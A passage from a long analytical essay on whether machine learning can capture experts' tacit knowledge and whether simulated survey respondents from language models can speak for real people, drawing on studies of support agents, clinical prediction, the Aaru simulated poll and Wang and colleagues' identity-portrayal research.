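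Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition. In a network, "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical property. Budding replies that this requirement is too strict. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She holds that this similarity is enough to send related inputs down the same path.

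Her evidence for a common mechanism comes from an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They located a part of the network that seemed to hold the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed its weights so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The new location mostly carried over to paraphrases, while most unrelated facts stayed as they were. If the model had only memorised sentences, the edit should have changed its response to just one sentence.

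Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to spread or altered other facts, and a later team found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether Meng's team had found where the fact was stored. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense also differs somewhat from the nurse's skill, since anyone can state where the Eiffel Tower is, and so could GPT-J. Budding's argument makes it hard to maintain that neural networks by their nature cannot have unstated knowledge, but it leaves open whether any of them has a particular expert's knowledge. Establishing that takes evidence from work.

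### The customer-support agents

The best-known evidence of this kind is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat for small American businesses that used a large company's software. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

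The company introduced an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Its developer had trained it further on past chats, each labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took and whether the company counted that agent among its top performers. Nobody had to write down what the top performers did. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them.

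The 1,636 agents who received the assistant got it at different times because only two people were available to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. On average, the assistant raised problems solved per hour by 0.30, or 15 per cent, from a base of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, while the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed. Managers chose who got the assistant first, so the rollout was not randomised. However, a pilot that randomly assigned the assistant to 22 agents gave similar results.

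The gains varied widely with agents' skill and experience. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more problems per hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth saw no such gain and did slightly worse on solving problems and satisfying customers. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

That is what one would expect if the assistant passed on to other agents the habits that the best agents already had. For more direct evidence, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the messages of high-skilled and low-skilled agents were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity stayed around 0.55 without the assistant and rose to 0.61 with it, and the low-skilled agents' writing changed more. The economists call this evidence only suggestive, because a change in what customers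 ask about would also change the text.

Outages provided another test of whether agents had learned from the assistant or were only copying its suggestions. It sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, in one case because an engineer ran a load test. If agents had only been copying, they should have slowed to their old pace. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but after three months they finished chats faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. These estimates are noisy, and oddly, the time savings look larger during outages than in normal working, perhaps because different problems came in. The economists also knew only how long these chats took, not whether the agent had solved the problem.

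So a machine passed something useful from better agents to worse ones, who seem to have retained some of it. It is harder to say how much of it was tacit. Good agents may well be unable to fully describe how they diagnose a fault by asking the right questions early. But the assistant also supplied links to documents, which are explicit knowledge, and stock phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which a manager could have written down. It also improved the agents' English, and the study did not separate these effects.

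A newer and larger randomised experiment makes the result look less general. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Access shortened the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2 per cent and raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points out of five. It had no detectable effect on the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, which was 38 per cent.

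The weaker agents again gained most. Among the top fifth by earlier ratings, ratings fell and more customers returned. Ni and colleagues think this happened because the assistant disrupted the way these agents worked, not because they knew something that it lacked. Agents handled several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer in the later stages. Few of them seem to have trusted it too much, since they followed its suggestions less often than other agents did.

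### Formulas against clinicians

Some customer support agents are measurably better than others, so there are good examples for machines to learn from. In other fields, researchers have asked whether the experts' judgement was worth copying at all.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl, himself a practising therapist, compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the information in his or her head, while statistical prediction combines it using a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum of test scores. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, on matters such as success in training and whether prisoners would break parole. In almost all of them, the rule did at least as well as the professionals.

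Kahneman describes one of these studies in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Fourteen counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. They also had school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one of the tests was more accurate than eleven of the counsellors.

Later reviews mostly confirm Meehl's result, but with smaller margins than his admirers sometimes suggest. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine, psychology and other fields, and found that rules were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent, with little difference in the rest. The experts' experience made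 little difference. They did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, though tacit knowledge might have been expected to help there. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) found a small advantage for rules, about an eighth of a standard deviation, in its strictest set of mental-health studies. The gap is wider in hiring, where *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel and colleagues, 2013) found that combining the same information by rule rather than by judgement improved predictions of job performance by more than 50 per cent.

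Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he found the weighted sum of test scores that best reproduced the clinician's judgements. Most of these models were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

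This sounds impossible but has a simple explanation. Write a clinician's judgement as *J* = *M* + *e*, where *M* is the part that the weighted sum reproduces and *e* is everything else, including the effects of tiredness and of the previous patient. If *e* has no connection with the truth, then

correlation of *J* with the truth = correlation of *M* with the truth × SD(*M*)/SD(*J*)

where SD is the standard deviation, or spread. Since *e* adds to the spread of *J*, the last fraction is less than one, and removing *e* improves the prediction. But *e* would also contain any feel for patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, which is just the sort of thing clinicians believed they had. If they had had much of it, removing *e* would have made the predictions worse.

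Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test profiles, so they could not notice cues in the patients themselves, comparable to a bleeding heel. Researchers can also run such comparisons only where somebody has recorded the inputs as numbers and the outcome later became known. Within those limits, the studies are strong evidence that professionals are often mistaken when they feel they know more than the formula.

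### When to trust an intuition

The sepsis nurses and Meehl's counsellors were all experienced professionals relying on judgement. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, valid cues and a proper chance to learn them, explain the difference between the two groups.

A cue is valid if it has a stable connection with what happens next, even if the outcome remains uncertain. Poker involves a lot of chance, but a good player's reading of the odds is still useful. A proper opportunity to learn means long practice with quick, clear feedback.

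Feedback can be plentiful and still misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands in between, so he spread the infection himself. When the patients fell ill, he became more confident in his hunches.

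They also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their members perform. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants did well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and people who select staff did badly. The same person can also be good at some judgements and bad at others. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient takes a remark, but seldom learns how the patient is doing ten years later, and so may be good at predicting a patient's immediate reactions but poor at predicting how the patient will do in the long term.

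A machine also needs a regular connection between cues and outcomes, and cases in which the outcome is known. Where these exist, Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to outperform people when cues are weak, because people miss faint regularities and apply them unevenly, and when cues are nearly perfect, because people's attention lapses. They add that an algorithm is worth building only if, among other things, its builders are confident that they have the right list of variables and conditions are unlikely to change. Experts therefore have their best chance where cues and feedback are good but the algorithm's list of variables omits some of the cues. Only experiments can show how often experts use those omitted cues well.

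### Answers that can be checked

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published by Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and the proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using a language in which a computer checks every step.

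Mathematicians rely partly on a sense of which approach is promising that they find hard to explain. A model that proves a theorem either has a comparable sense or works in another way, and the proof's validity does not depend on which. Machines will therefore not necessarily do badly in a field because its experts rely on tacit skill.

Mathematics, however, meets Kahneman and Klein's second condition unusually well. A proof checker accepts or rejects an attempt without relying on anyone's opinion, and a developer can run it as often as computing power allows. Child protection caseworkers have no such check. If the agency removes a child from home, nobody finds out whether the child would have come to harm there. If the child stays, any harm may take years to come to light or never do so, and if there is no harm, the caseworker's visits may have prevented it. Developers must therefore train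 a system on something else. If they use past caseworkers' verdicts, it will learn the caseworkers' mistakes along with their skill. If they use a substitute outcome, such as a second report to the agency within a year, it will learn to predict reports, which depend on whether neighbours contact the agency as well as on how parents behave. The Alibaba experiment shows that two reasonable measures of success can diverge even in a simple job, since customers gave higher ratings but returned at the same rate.

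Success at proofs is thus good evidence about how well machines will do other work that can be reliably checked, such as much of programming. For work that can't be reliably checked, it mainly shows that a lack of written rules is not the obstacle.

### What leaves no trace

The objection that many skills leave little trace in data still stands. Customer support suits the method unusually well because agents do nearly all their work for customers as text in a chat window. Even there, the assistant made no suggestion when it had too little training data for the situation. It shortened chats by about 10 per cent for the most common topics, 14 per cent for moderately rare ones and 11 per cent for the rarest tenth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the reductions were smaller at both ends because agents already knew how to handle the common problems and the assistant had too few examples of the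 rarest ones to learn from.

Good records would not be enough either. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a system their company is developing to learn a professional's methods by observation. They face the problem Collins raised, that the same examples fit many rules, and add that a single kind of record, such as text, captures only part of what a professional does. For that reason, they limit the system to work done in text.

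Defenders of machine learning can answer that a machine with a record of outcomes may need nothing from experts, because it can find its own cues. Moorman and colleagues (2011) tested this with premature babies in *Mortality Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristic Monitoring in Very Low Birth Weight Neonates*. Their monitor calculates the risk of sepsis from subtle changes in the heartbeat, such as reduced variability, that staff can hardly see on an ordinary screen. In a randomised trial with 3,003 babies, 8.1 per cent died when staff could see the score and 10.2 per cent when they could not. The score did not use signs such as mottled skin or a rounded belly. But staff decided how to respond to each score, so the trial supports using the monitor alongside nurses and doesn't show what would happen without them.

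Simple formulas often depend on people to choose and assess their inputs. The Apgar score, which the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar published in 1953, rates a newborn from 0 to 2 on heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, and adds up the five numbers. Someone had to choose those signs, and someone has to look at the baby and judge its colour. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people are good at picking out what matters but poor at combining it, so a formula with crude weights can beat the expert who chose its variables. Meehl's result is therefore a much stronger reason to let a formula combine the information than to dispense with the people who choose and assess it.

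The supply of examples may also shrink. At the software company, the top agents followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work. Their chats were the best material for training its next version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions may be worse at new problems if the best agents stop working out their own answers, and they ask whether companies should pay these agents for the data they provide. They found no decline in the assistant during the study, but few agents in their data had used it for more than five months.

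## The case that simulated people cannot speak for real ones

Silicon sampling is the use of a language model to answer questions in place of real people. A hospital could use it to predict what parents would say about its visiting rules, but it could check the answers only by asking the parents. Critics object that the model has not been through what the parents have, that it learned about them largely from other people, and that nobody gave it the right to answer for them.

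### A poll that asked nobody

In March 2026 the American news site Axios interviewed Olivia Walton, who founded a maternal health centre at the non-profit Heartland Forward. Its story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), cited new findings by a firm called Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Axios did not at first mention that Aaru had run a computer simulation and had not asked any real people, as Weatherby and Recht pointed out in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*.

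Axios then described Aaru in the story as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change. It did not withdraw the finding, and it still wrote in the corrected sentence that Aaru's findings "show" whom a majority of people trust.

The figures were 52.6 per cent for physicians and 52.1 per cent for nurses. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) explains at the end that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals "built from real demographic and behavioral data", and claims this avoids bias and tired respondents. The election newsletter Silver Bulletin complained that the explanation doesn't really cover how the model works.

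On the same day, Axios' *Thursday's health stories* (2026) carried the Walton story next to an Ipsos poll of 1,225 adults on weight-loss drugs, which had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. With that margin, a result of 52.6 per cent would have a range of 49.7 to 55.5 per cent, so even a real poll of that size could not have firmly established a majority. Aaru could shrink the apparent margin to less than half a point by simulating 50,000 people, but this would only measure more precisely how its own model tends to answer. 50+1 (2026), a website that averages polls, excludes simulated polls partly because extra simulated respondents add no information about the public.

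Heartland Forward also reported that nearly 60 per cent of respondents had been through complications in pregnancy or childbirth or were close to someone who had. Its press release called these respondents "Americans" (Heartland Forward, 2026), but they were simulated, so they had never been pregnant and had no friends or relatives. Twelve days after the interview, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated another of the figures, that 88 per cent of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue. It credited the non-profit and did not mention the simulation.

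In June the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, amended its code of ethics. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only humans count as participants, and researchers should not call data created by AI a "poll" or "survey". They may still publish such data if they label it.

The finding about doctors may well be true. Most real people surveyed have long said they trust their own doctor, and a model trained on reports of those surveys could easily produce the same answer. Anyone who objects to simulated respondents therefore needs to explain what their answers lack even when they are correct.

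### What Mary could predict

The philosopher Frank Jackson made the best-known argument that people learn some things only by experiencing them. In 1982 he imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour vision from lectures on a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time.

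The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets out Jackson's argument against physicalism, which is roughly the view that the physical facts are all the facts. If physicalism were true, Mary would have known everything about colour vision before she left. But when she leaves, she seems to learn what it is like to see colours, and this seems to include new truths. Jackson concluded that physicalism is false.

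By the time of his *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson no longer held that Mary learns something new about how things are. Other philosophers say she gains a kind of know-how, such as the ability to recognise red when she sees it. Whether Mary gains a fact or an ability, her lectures did not give it to her, and a language model that has processed thousands of accounts of childbirth seems to be in a similar position.

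But Mary would make an excellent simulated respondent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes a passage in which she knows how light from the sky leads people to say "The sky is blue". She could predict every answer to a survey about colour without ever having seen colour herself. Jackson's argument may show that a simulated mother doesn't know what labour is like, but it gives no reason to expect her answers to differ from a real mother's.

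The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the taste of durian as an example of something that description cannot convey, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. She calls an experience transformative if it both teaches a person something of this kind and changes what they care about. Her main example is having a child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to become parents by imagining what it would be like for them.

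If Paul is right, a hospital should be wary of asking childless people what they would want as parents. A model has an advantage over them because its training text includes what many parents wrote after having children. It loses that advantage when an experience is new to everyone. The first hundred people to receive a new kind of implant may come to care about something nobody expected, and no text will describe it until they tell someone.

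Several philosophers think that Paul exaggerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two replies to her. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. Amy Kind argues that someone with a good enough imagination can use the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Paul answers Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have been through the transformation. The replies are least convincing for people who gain or lose a sense, because nothing in their earlier lives is similar enough.

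Sarah Moss's contribution to this debate bears most directly on simulation. Suppose half of the women who give birth call the experience miraculous. A pregnant woman might conclude that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it so. But if only 10 per cent of those who refuse an epidural, an injection that numbs the pain, call it miraculous, the first figure does not apply to a woman who will refuse one. To rely on that figure, she must know that she isn't in any such exceptional group, and she often can't know this when the experience is transformative. The same problem arises with simulated respondents, because a profile that gives age, income and county may omit the fact on which the answer depends.

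### What people are placed to notice

Standpoint theory concerns what people notice, so it would matter even if Mary learned nothing when she left her room. Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and other feminist theorists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, partly from Marx's idea that workers can see things about a factory that its owners miss. They held that people's position in society affects which facts they come across and which questions occur to them. People with little power often have to understand the powerful to get by, while the powerful can get by knowing much less about them.

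The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (not to be confused with Harry Collins) wrote in 1986 about Black women who worked as servants in white American homes. They saw up close how the families lived and what they took for granted, but never belonged to those families. She called this position the "outsider within", and thought that Black women in sociology could make similar use of it.

The theory's main defenders deny that it makes members of an oppressed group automatically right about their own situation, though critics sometimes read it that way. The philosopher Alison Wylie has argued that the theory doesn't have to assume such automatic authority, or that all members of a group are alike. On her account, people in some positions have a better chance of noticing certain things, but they still have to compare their experiences and work out what those experiences mean. Someone else can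 learn what they found by listening to them.

Much of this knowledge is therefore explicit. The wheelchair user who knows that a ramp ices over every January can say so, and a model could learn it if she wrote it down somewhere that developers collect text. So standpoint theory supports a claim about present systems and their training text, but it does not show that no machine could ever have this knowledge.

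The published text that such models learn from portrays people unevenly. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, observes that society readily offers disabled people the role of "brave inspiration" but not that of a "thriving person in an unconventional body". A model that learns common ways of writing about disability has probably been trained on many more examples of the first description than of the second.

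### Portraits by outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models' answers resemble those of a group's members or those of outsiders imagining how members would answer. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of a different group would.

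The researchers then told four language models from 2023 (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) to speak from the perspective of someone with each identity living in America. For each question, they collected 100 free-text answers from each model and each human group.

One question was what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Two were about political topics such as immigration and healthcare. The researchers used a large election survey to choose the topics where identity made the most difference, so this was a deliberately hard test. Other tasks included judging whether a message was offensive.

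To compare free-text answers, a program first removed words that named the identity and turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For each of the model's answers, it found the most similar answer by a real member of the group and the most similar imitation by an outsider, and measured which was closer. The researchers repeated the comparison with five other measures of similarity. With six measures and four models, each identity had 24 comparisons on the first question and 48 on the two political ones. This is how often the model was closer to the outsiders by a statistically significant margin:

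| Identity given to the model | "What is it like to be ...?" | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |

On the political questions, the models' answers also sounded more like those of outsiders in just over half of the comparisons for women (26 of 48) and for Generation Z, people then aged 18 to 26 (27 of 48). Wang and colleagues found no such effect when the task was to judge or reword a message, because identity made little difference to those answers.

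One model's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, began with regret at being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". A blind person with views on immigration would be unlikely to start there. Some of the gap may come from how the category was defined, however. The researchers included colour-blind people, and answers written as if by a blind person would have sounded wrong to them for that reason alone. The counts also overlap because all six measures use the same answers, so 18 of 24 should not be read as 18 successes in 24 separate experiments.

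Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the training text. Most online writing doesn't state its author's identity. When a blind woman writes about immigration, she usually has no reason to mention her sight, so the model learns from her post without learning that a blind person wrote it. Text containing the words "a blind woman" is often written about her by somebody else. A prompt that names the identity therefore draws more on writing about the group than on writing by its members. This would also explain the result for white people, who rarely mention their own race, though others do mention it.

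The researchers partly tested this explanation by using names, since writers' names often appear beside their text. When they gave the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the words "Black man", its answers usually moved closer to those of real Black men. Names had the same effect for Black women but helped less with white people. The method does not work for blind or non-binary people, because readers cannot identify them by name.

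### Flattened groups

The models also made members of a group sound too alike. On nearly every measure, their 100 answers varied less than those of 100 real people. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. When the models answered as non-binary people, they often wrote that others ignored their pronouns, as if the difficulty were the same for everyone. One real participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

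The researchers blame the way developers train models. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and they argue that this rewards the likeliest answer and discourages a range of answers. That is not quite right as it stands. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would give one answer and 40 per cent another, and the model gives the first answer probability *p*. Its average penalty is

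−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* is exactly 0.6. A model that put 99 per cent on the common answer would do much worse, at 1.85. With enough text that came from the group itself, this penalty would teach a model to vary its answers as the group does.

For small groups there is seldom that much text, and much of it was written by people outside the group, so the model has little to distinguish one non-binary person from another. The later training that turns a model into an assistant probably flattens groups further. If the people or programs grading its answers even slightly prefer one answer, the model scores best by giving that answer every time. Wang and colleagues suspect something like this in the two GPT models, whose answers were especially flat. They also tested Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, included as a model that had not gone through alignment, the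 training that steers a model towards approved behaviour. Its answers were still flatter than people's, so this cannot be the whole cause.

The researchers also tried raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. GPT-4 began to produce gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. When the aim was only to collect a wide range of ideas, the researchers never needed to use race or gender. Invented descriptions of individuals, with details such as pets and favourite meals, usually produced the most variety, and star signs also worked well on one model.

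Wang and colleagues expect both faults to last as long as developers train models mainly to predict online text that doesn't identify its authors. They make no claim about models trained in other ways, such as on text linked to its authors' identities. Tests on newer models are needed to show how much has changed since 2023.

### Being asked

A perfect simulation would answer the objections in the last two sections, but others would remain. Even if a model could predict every voter's ballot correctly, few people would agree to cancel the election, because predicting a citizen's vote is not the same as the citizen casting it. Wang and colleagues quote a warning by the scholar Katrina Geddes about the effect of such forecasts: "When prediction is cheap, allowing individuals to retain decisional autonomy will feel increasingly costly."

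A forecast does not act for people in the sense that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin described in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She distinguished acting for people from standing for them by resemblance, as a portrait does, or an assembly whose members match the population in age and sex. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) quotes her definition of acting for people as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Pitkin added that the people represented must be able to judge and act for themselves, so a representative who keeps going against their wishes owes them an explanation.

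Simulated parents can at best closely resemble real ones. Real parents cannot instruct them or complain to them, and if real parents change their minds, the simulated ones keep giving the same answers until somebody supplies new data. Nate Silver, the founder of Silver Bulletin, argues that a model may estimate well what a rarely surveyed group thinks, but will miss a shift in the group's opinion unless someone asks the people themselves.

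Other people have long answered for disabled people. The disability movement's slogan, "Nothing about us without us", became widely known in the 1990s, and the 2006 United Nations convention on disabled people's rights obliges governments to consult them closely through the organisations that represent them. Wang and colleagues describe studies in which researchers blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind ones, although blindfolded people do not move through the world as blind people do. They also describe how parents and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's preference for acceptance and practical adjustments went unheard. These parents and carers knew the people they spoke for far better than any model could, but they still wanted something different.

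Agnew and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, developed this kind of objection into a general case against substitution. They reviewed 16 proposals for replacing research participants with AI, most of which listed greater speed as a benefit. Some of the problems they found were practical. For example, models invent things, and their information about public attitudes dates from their training. They accepted that technical progress might solve all of these practical problems. But they argued that substitution also conflicts with three values, and that better models cannot resolve this conflict.

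The first value is representation, which Agnew and colleagues understand much as Pitkin did. The second is inclusion, which means having some power over the process. A participant can withhold data, drop out, object to a question or report an unethical study to the authorities. Simulated participants do none of this on anyone's behalf, so the power passes to whoever runs the model. The third is understanding. Researchers make sense of an answer by assuming that, in the participant's place, they would see things much as the participant does. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien who wanders into a laboratory at night, bumps the computer mouse and registers a two on a seven-point scale of preference. The researcher can't add the two to the results because it may not reflect any preference at all. A language model's answers raise a milder form of the same doubt.

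The argument from understanding is the weakest of these, because accurate prediction does not require lived experience. Meteorologists trust a forecast that has often been right. A pollster could likewise trust a simulation that had repeatedly matched real answers, but would have to keep questioning real people to check it.

The argument from inclusion is strong where taking part gives people real influence, as when patients help to design a clinic. It is weaker for an ordinary poll, whose respondents choose neither the questions nor what happens to the results. AAPOR's code gives them the right to refuse, to stop and to skip any question, and their answers can embarrass the sponsor. But answering a poll does not authorise anyone to act, so the heading "A Clear National Mandate" in Heartland Forward's press release would have overstated the result even if Aaru had telephoned thousands of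 people.

### Who can speak for a group?

Members of a group differ from one another, though the argument so far may seem to assume that they share a point of view which outsiders lack. Blind people disagree about immigration, for example, and a rich blind lawyer may have more in common with other lawyers than with an unemployed blind man. These differences are a good reason not to treat one member's opinion as the group's. They are a bigger problem for simulation, because a prompt that names only an identity makes that identity the basis for every answer, whereas a pollster who questions a hundred blind people will hear them disagree. They also limit what Wang and colleagues could show, because their "insiders" were people who do paid studies online and may not be typical of their groups.

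The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a related point in his 2020 essay on "being-in-the-room privilege", which criticises people who sympathise with standpoint theory for habitually deferring to whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group. Those who get into a seminar or a boardroom have usually had advantages that most of the group lacks, so deferring to them can leave the rest of the group as unheard as before. He also denies that suffering reliably teaches people anything. He proposes spending less effort on deciding whom to defer to inside the room and more on building institutions that serve the people outside it.

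Táíwò's argument favours a properly drawn random sample, in which a poor mother in rural Arkansas has the same chance of selection as a professor, over both a simulation and a single spokesperson. A company selling simulations might still welcome the argument, because it can simulate people who are never consulted. But a model learns from people whose writing developers collected, and they are also a selected group. Wang and colleagues point out that 37 per cent of the world's population had never used the internet.

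Elected representatives pose a harder problem for the critics, since they routinely speak for people unlike themselves. A man can represent women in parliament, and a childless member can argue for better maternity wards. A representative therefore needs neither shared experience nor resemblance, so the arguments from Mary and from standpoint theory cannot by themselves disqualify a machine. But members of parliament do have a connection to their voters, who chose them, can demand explanations and can vote for someone else next time.

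In principle, people could give a simulation some connection of this kind. A patients' association might commission one, let its members check and correct the answers and publish objections, and shut it down if they stopped trusting it. The simulation's standing would then come from the association, as a hired spokesperson's does. Agnew and colleagues allow for something similar if participants help set the agenda and can supervise their substitutes. They add that some communities may be glad to give up the work of taking part, and that researchers should ask them. Nothing in Heartland Forward's description of its poll suggests that any real mother had chosen the simulated ones, seen their answers or had a way to object to them.

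## The case for simulating populations

Very few people now answer pollsters. Telephone polls by the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, had a response rate of 36 per cent in 1997 and 6 per cent in 2018. Many pollsters have since moved online, where some respondents use language models to answer faster, according to *It’s kind of like magic* (Key, 2026).

The people who answer also differ from those who don't, so pollsters adjust their results. Suppose 60 per cent of adults have no degree, but only 40 per cent of respondents lack one. The pollster counts each answer from a person without a degree 1.5 times and each graduate's answer 0.67 times. If 70 per cent of the respondents without degrees and 40 per cent of the graduates support a policy, the adjustment raises estimated support from 52 to 58 per cent. It assumes that people without degrees who responded think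 like those who didn't, which is hard to check because the second group doesn't answer polls. Firms also weight answers differently, and 50+1 acknowledges that their choices can add errors.

A published poll is therefore already partly an estimate of what absent people would have said. Jenny Marlar and Zacc Ritter of the polling company Gallup present simulation as the next step in this tradition of statistical modelling (*Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*). But it is a large step, because weighting changes how much each real answer counts, while a simulation produces new answers.

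### From a list of traits to an answer

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of silicon sampling. The researchers used data from large American surveys to write a short first-person description of each of thousands of respondents, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." Each description ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for". They gave this text to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that continued whatever text it received. GPT-3 assigned a probability to each possible next word, and the researchers recorded a vote for whichever candidate's name was more probable.

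With today's models, researchers usually give instructions instead. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey. Each request to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 contained an introduction adapted from the survey interviewers' script, an example of the kind of output they wanted, and then the survey questions. They simulated each person 30 times, producing 60,360 sets of answers. This cost about $600 when they asked a few questions at a time and $300 when they asked them all at once. They recommend using the method "only with great caution", partly because the simulated opinions varied too little.

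Argyle and colleagues also had to deal with the fact that people who write online are not typical of the country. Their solution resembles weighting:

share choosing *V* = sum over all *B* of P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*)

Here *B* is a combination of traits, such as being an older white woman who votes Democrat, and P(*B*) is the share of such people in the real population, taken from a good survey. The language model estimates P(*V* | *B*), the chance that such a person would choose *V*. The mix of people therefore reflects the country rather than the internet, but the result still depends on how accurate the model's estimate is for each kind of person.

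### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues call the quality that a model needs algorithmic fidelity. They define it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. Critics often spoke of a model's bias as a single fault, such as a lean to the left. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, belonging to many groups, and that a suitable description could call up the right one. They set four criteria:

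- People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- People can work out from an answer what kind of person the description was about.
- The answers follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
- The answers show the same links between ideas, traits and behaviour as human data.

In one test, GPT-3 and real Americans each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Another 2,873 people then judged 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists to be human-written. They guessed the writer's party much better than chance from both kinds of list, though they were right more often with the human ones.

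In a second test, GPT-3's choice of presidential candidate matched the real person's reported vote 85 per cent of the time for 2012, 87 per cent for 2016 and 89 per cent for 2020. The descriptions included the person's party, which made the vote easier to predict. For strong partisans the match was about 97 per cent in each year. For independents who leaned to neither party it was 53 per cent in 2020, hardly better than chance.

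In a harder test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and asked it for the twelfth. On average, the links between answers were almost as strong as in the human data. They were looking for patterns across groups, and said their method did not imply that the model could simulate a specific individual.

### Two hours of someone's life

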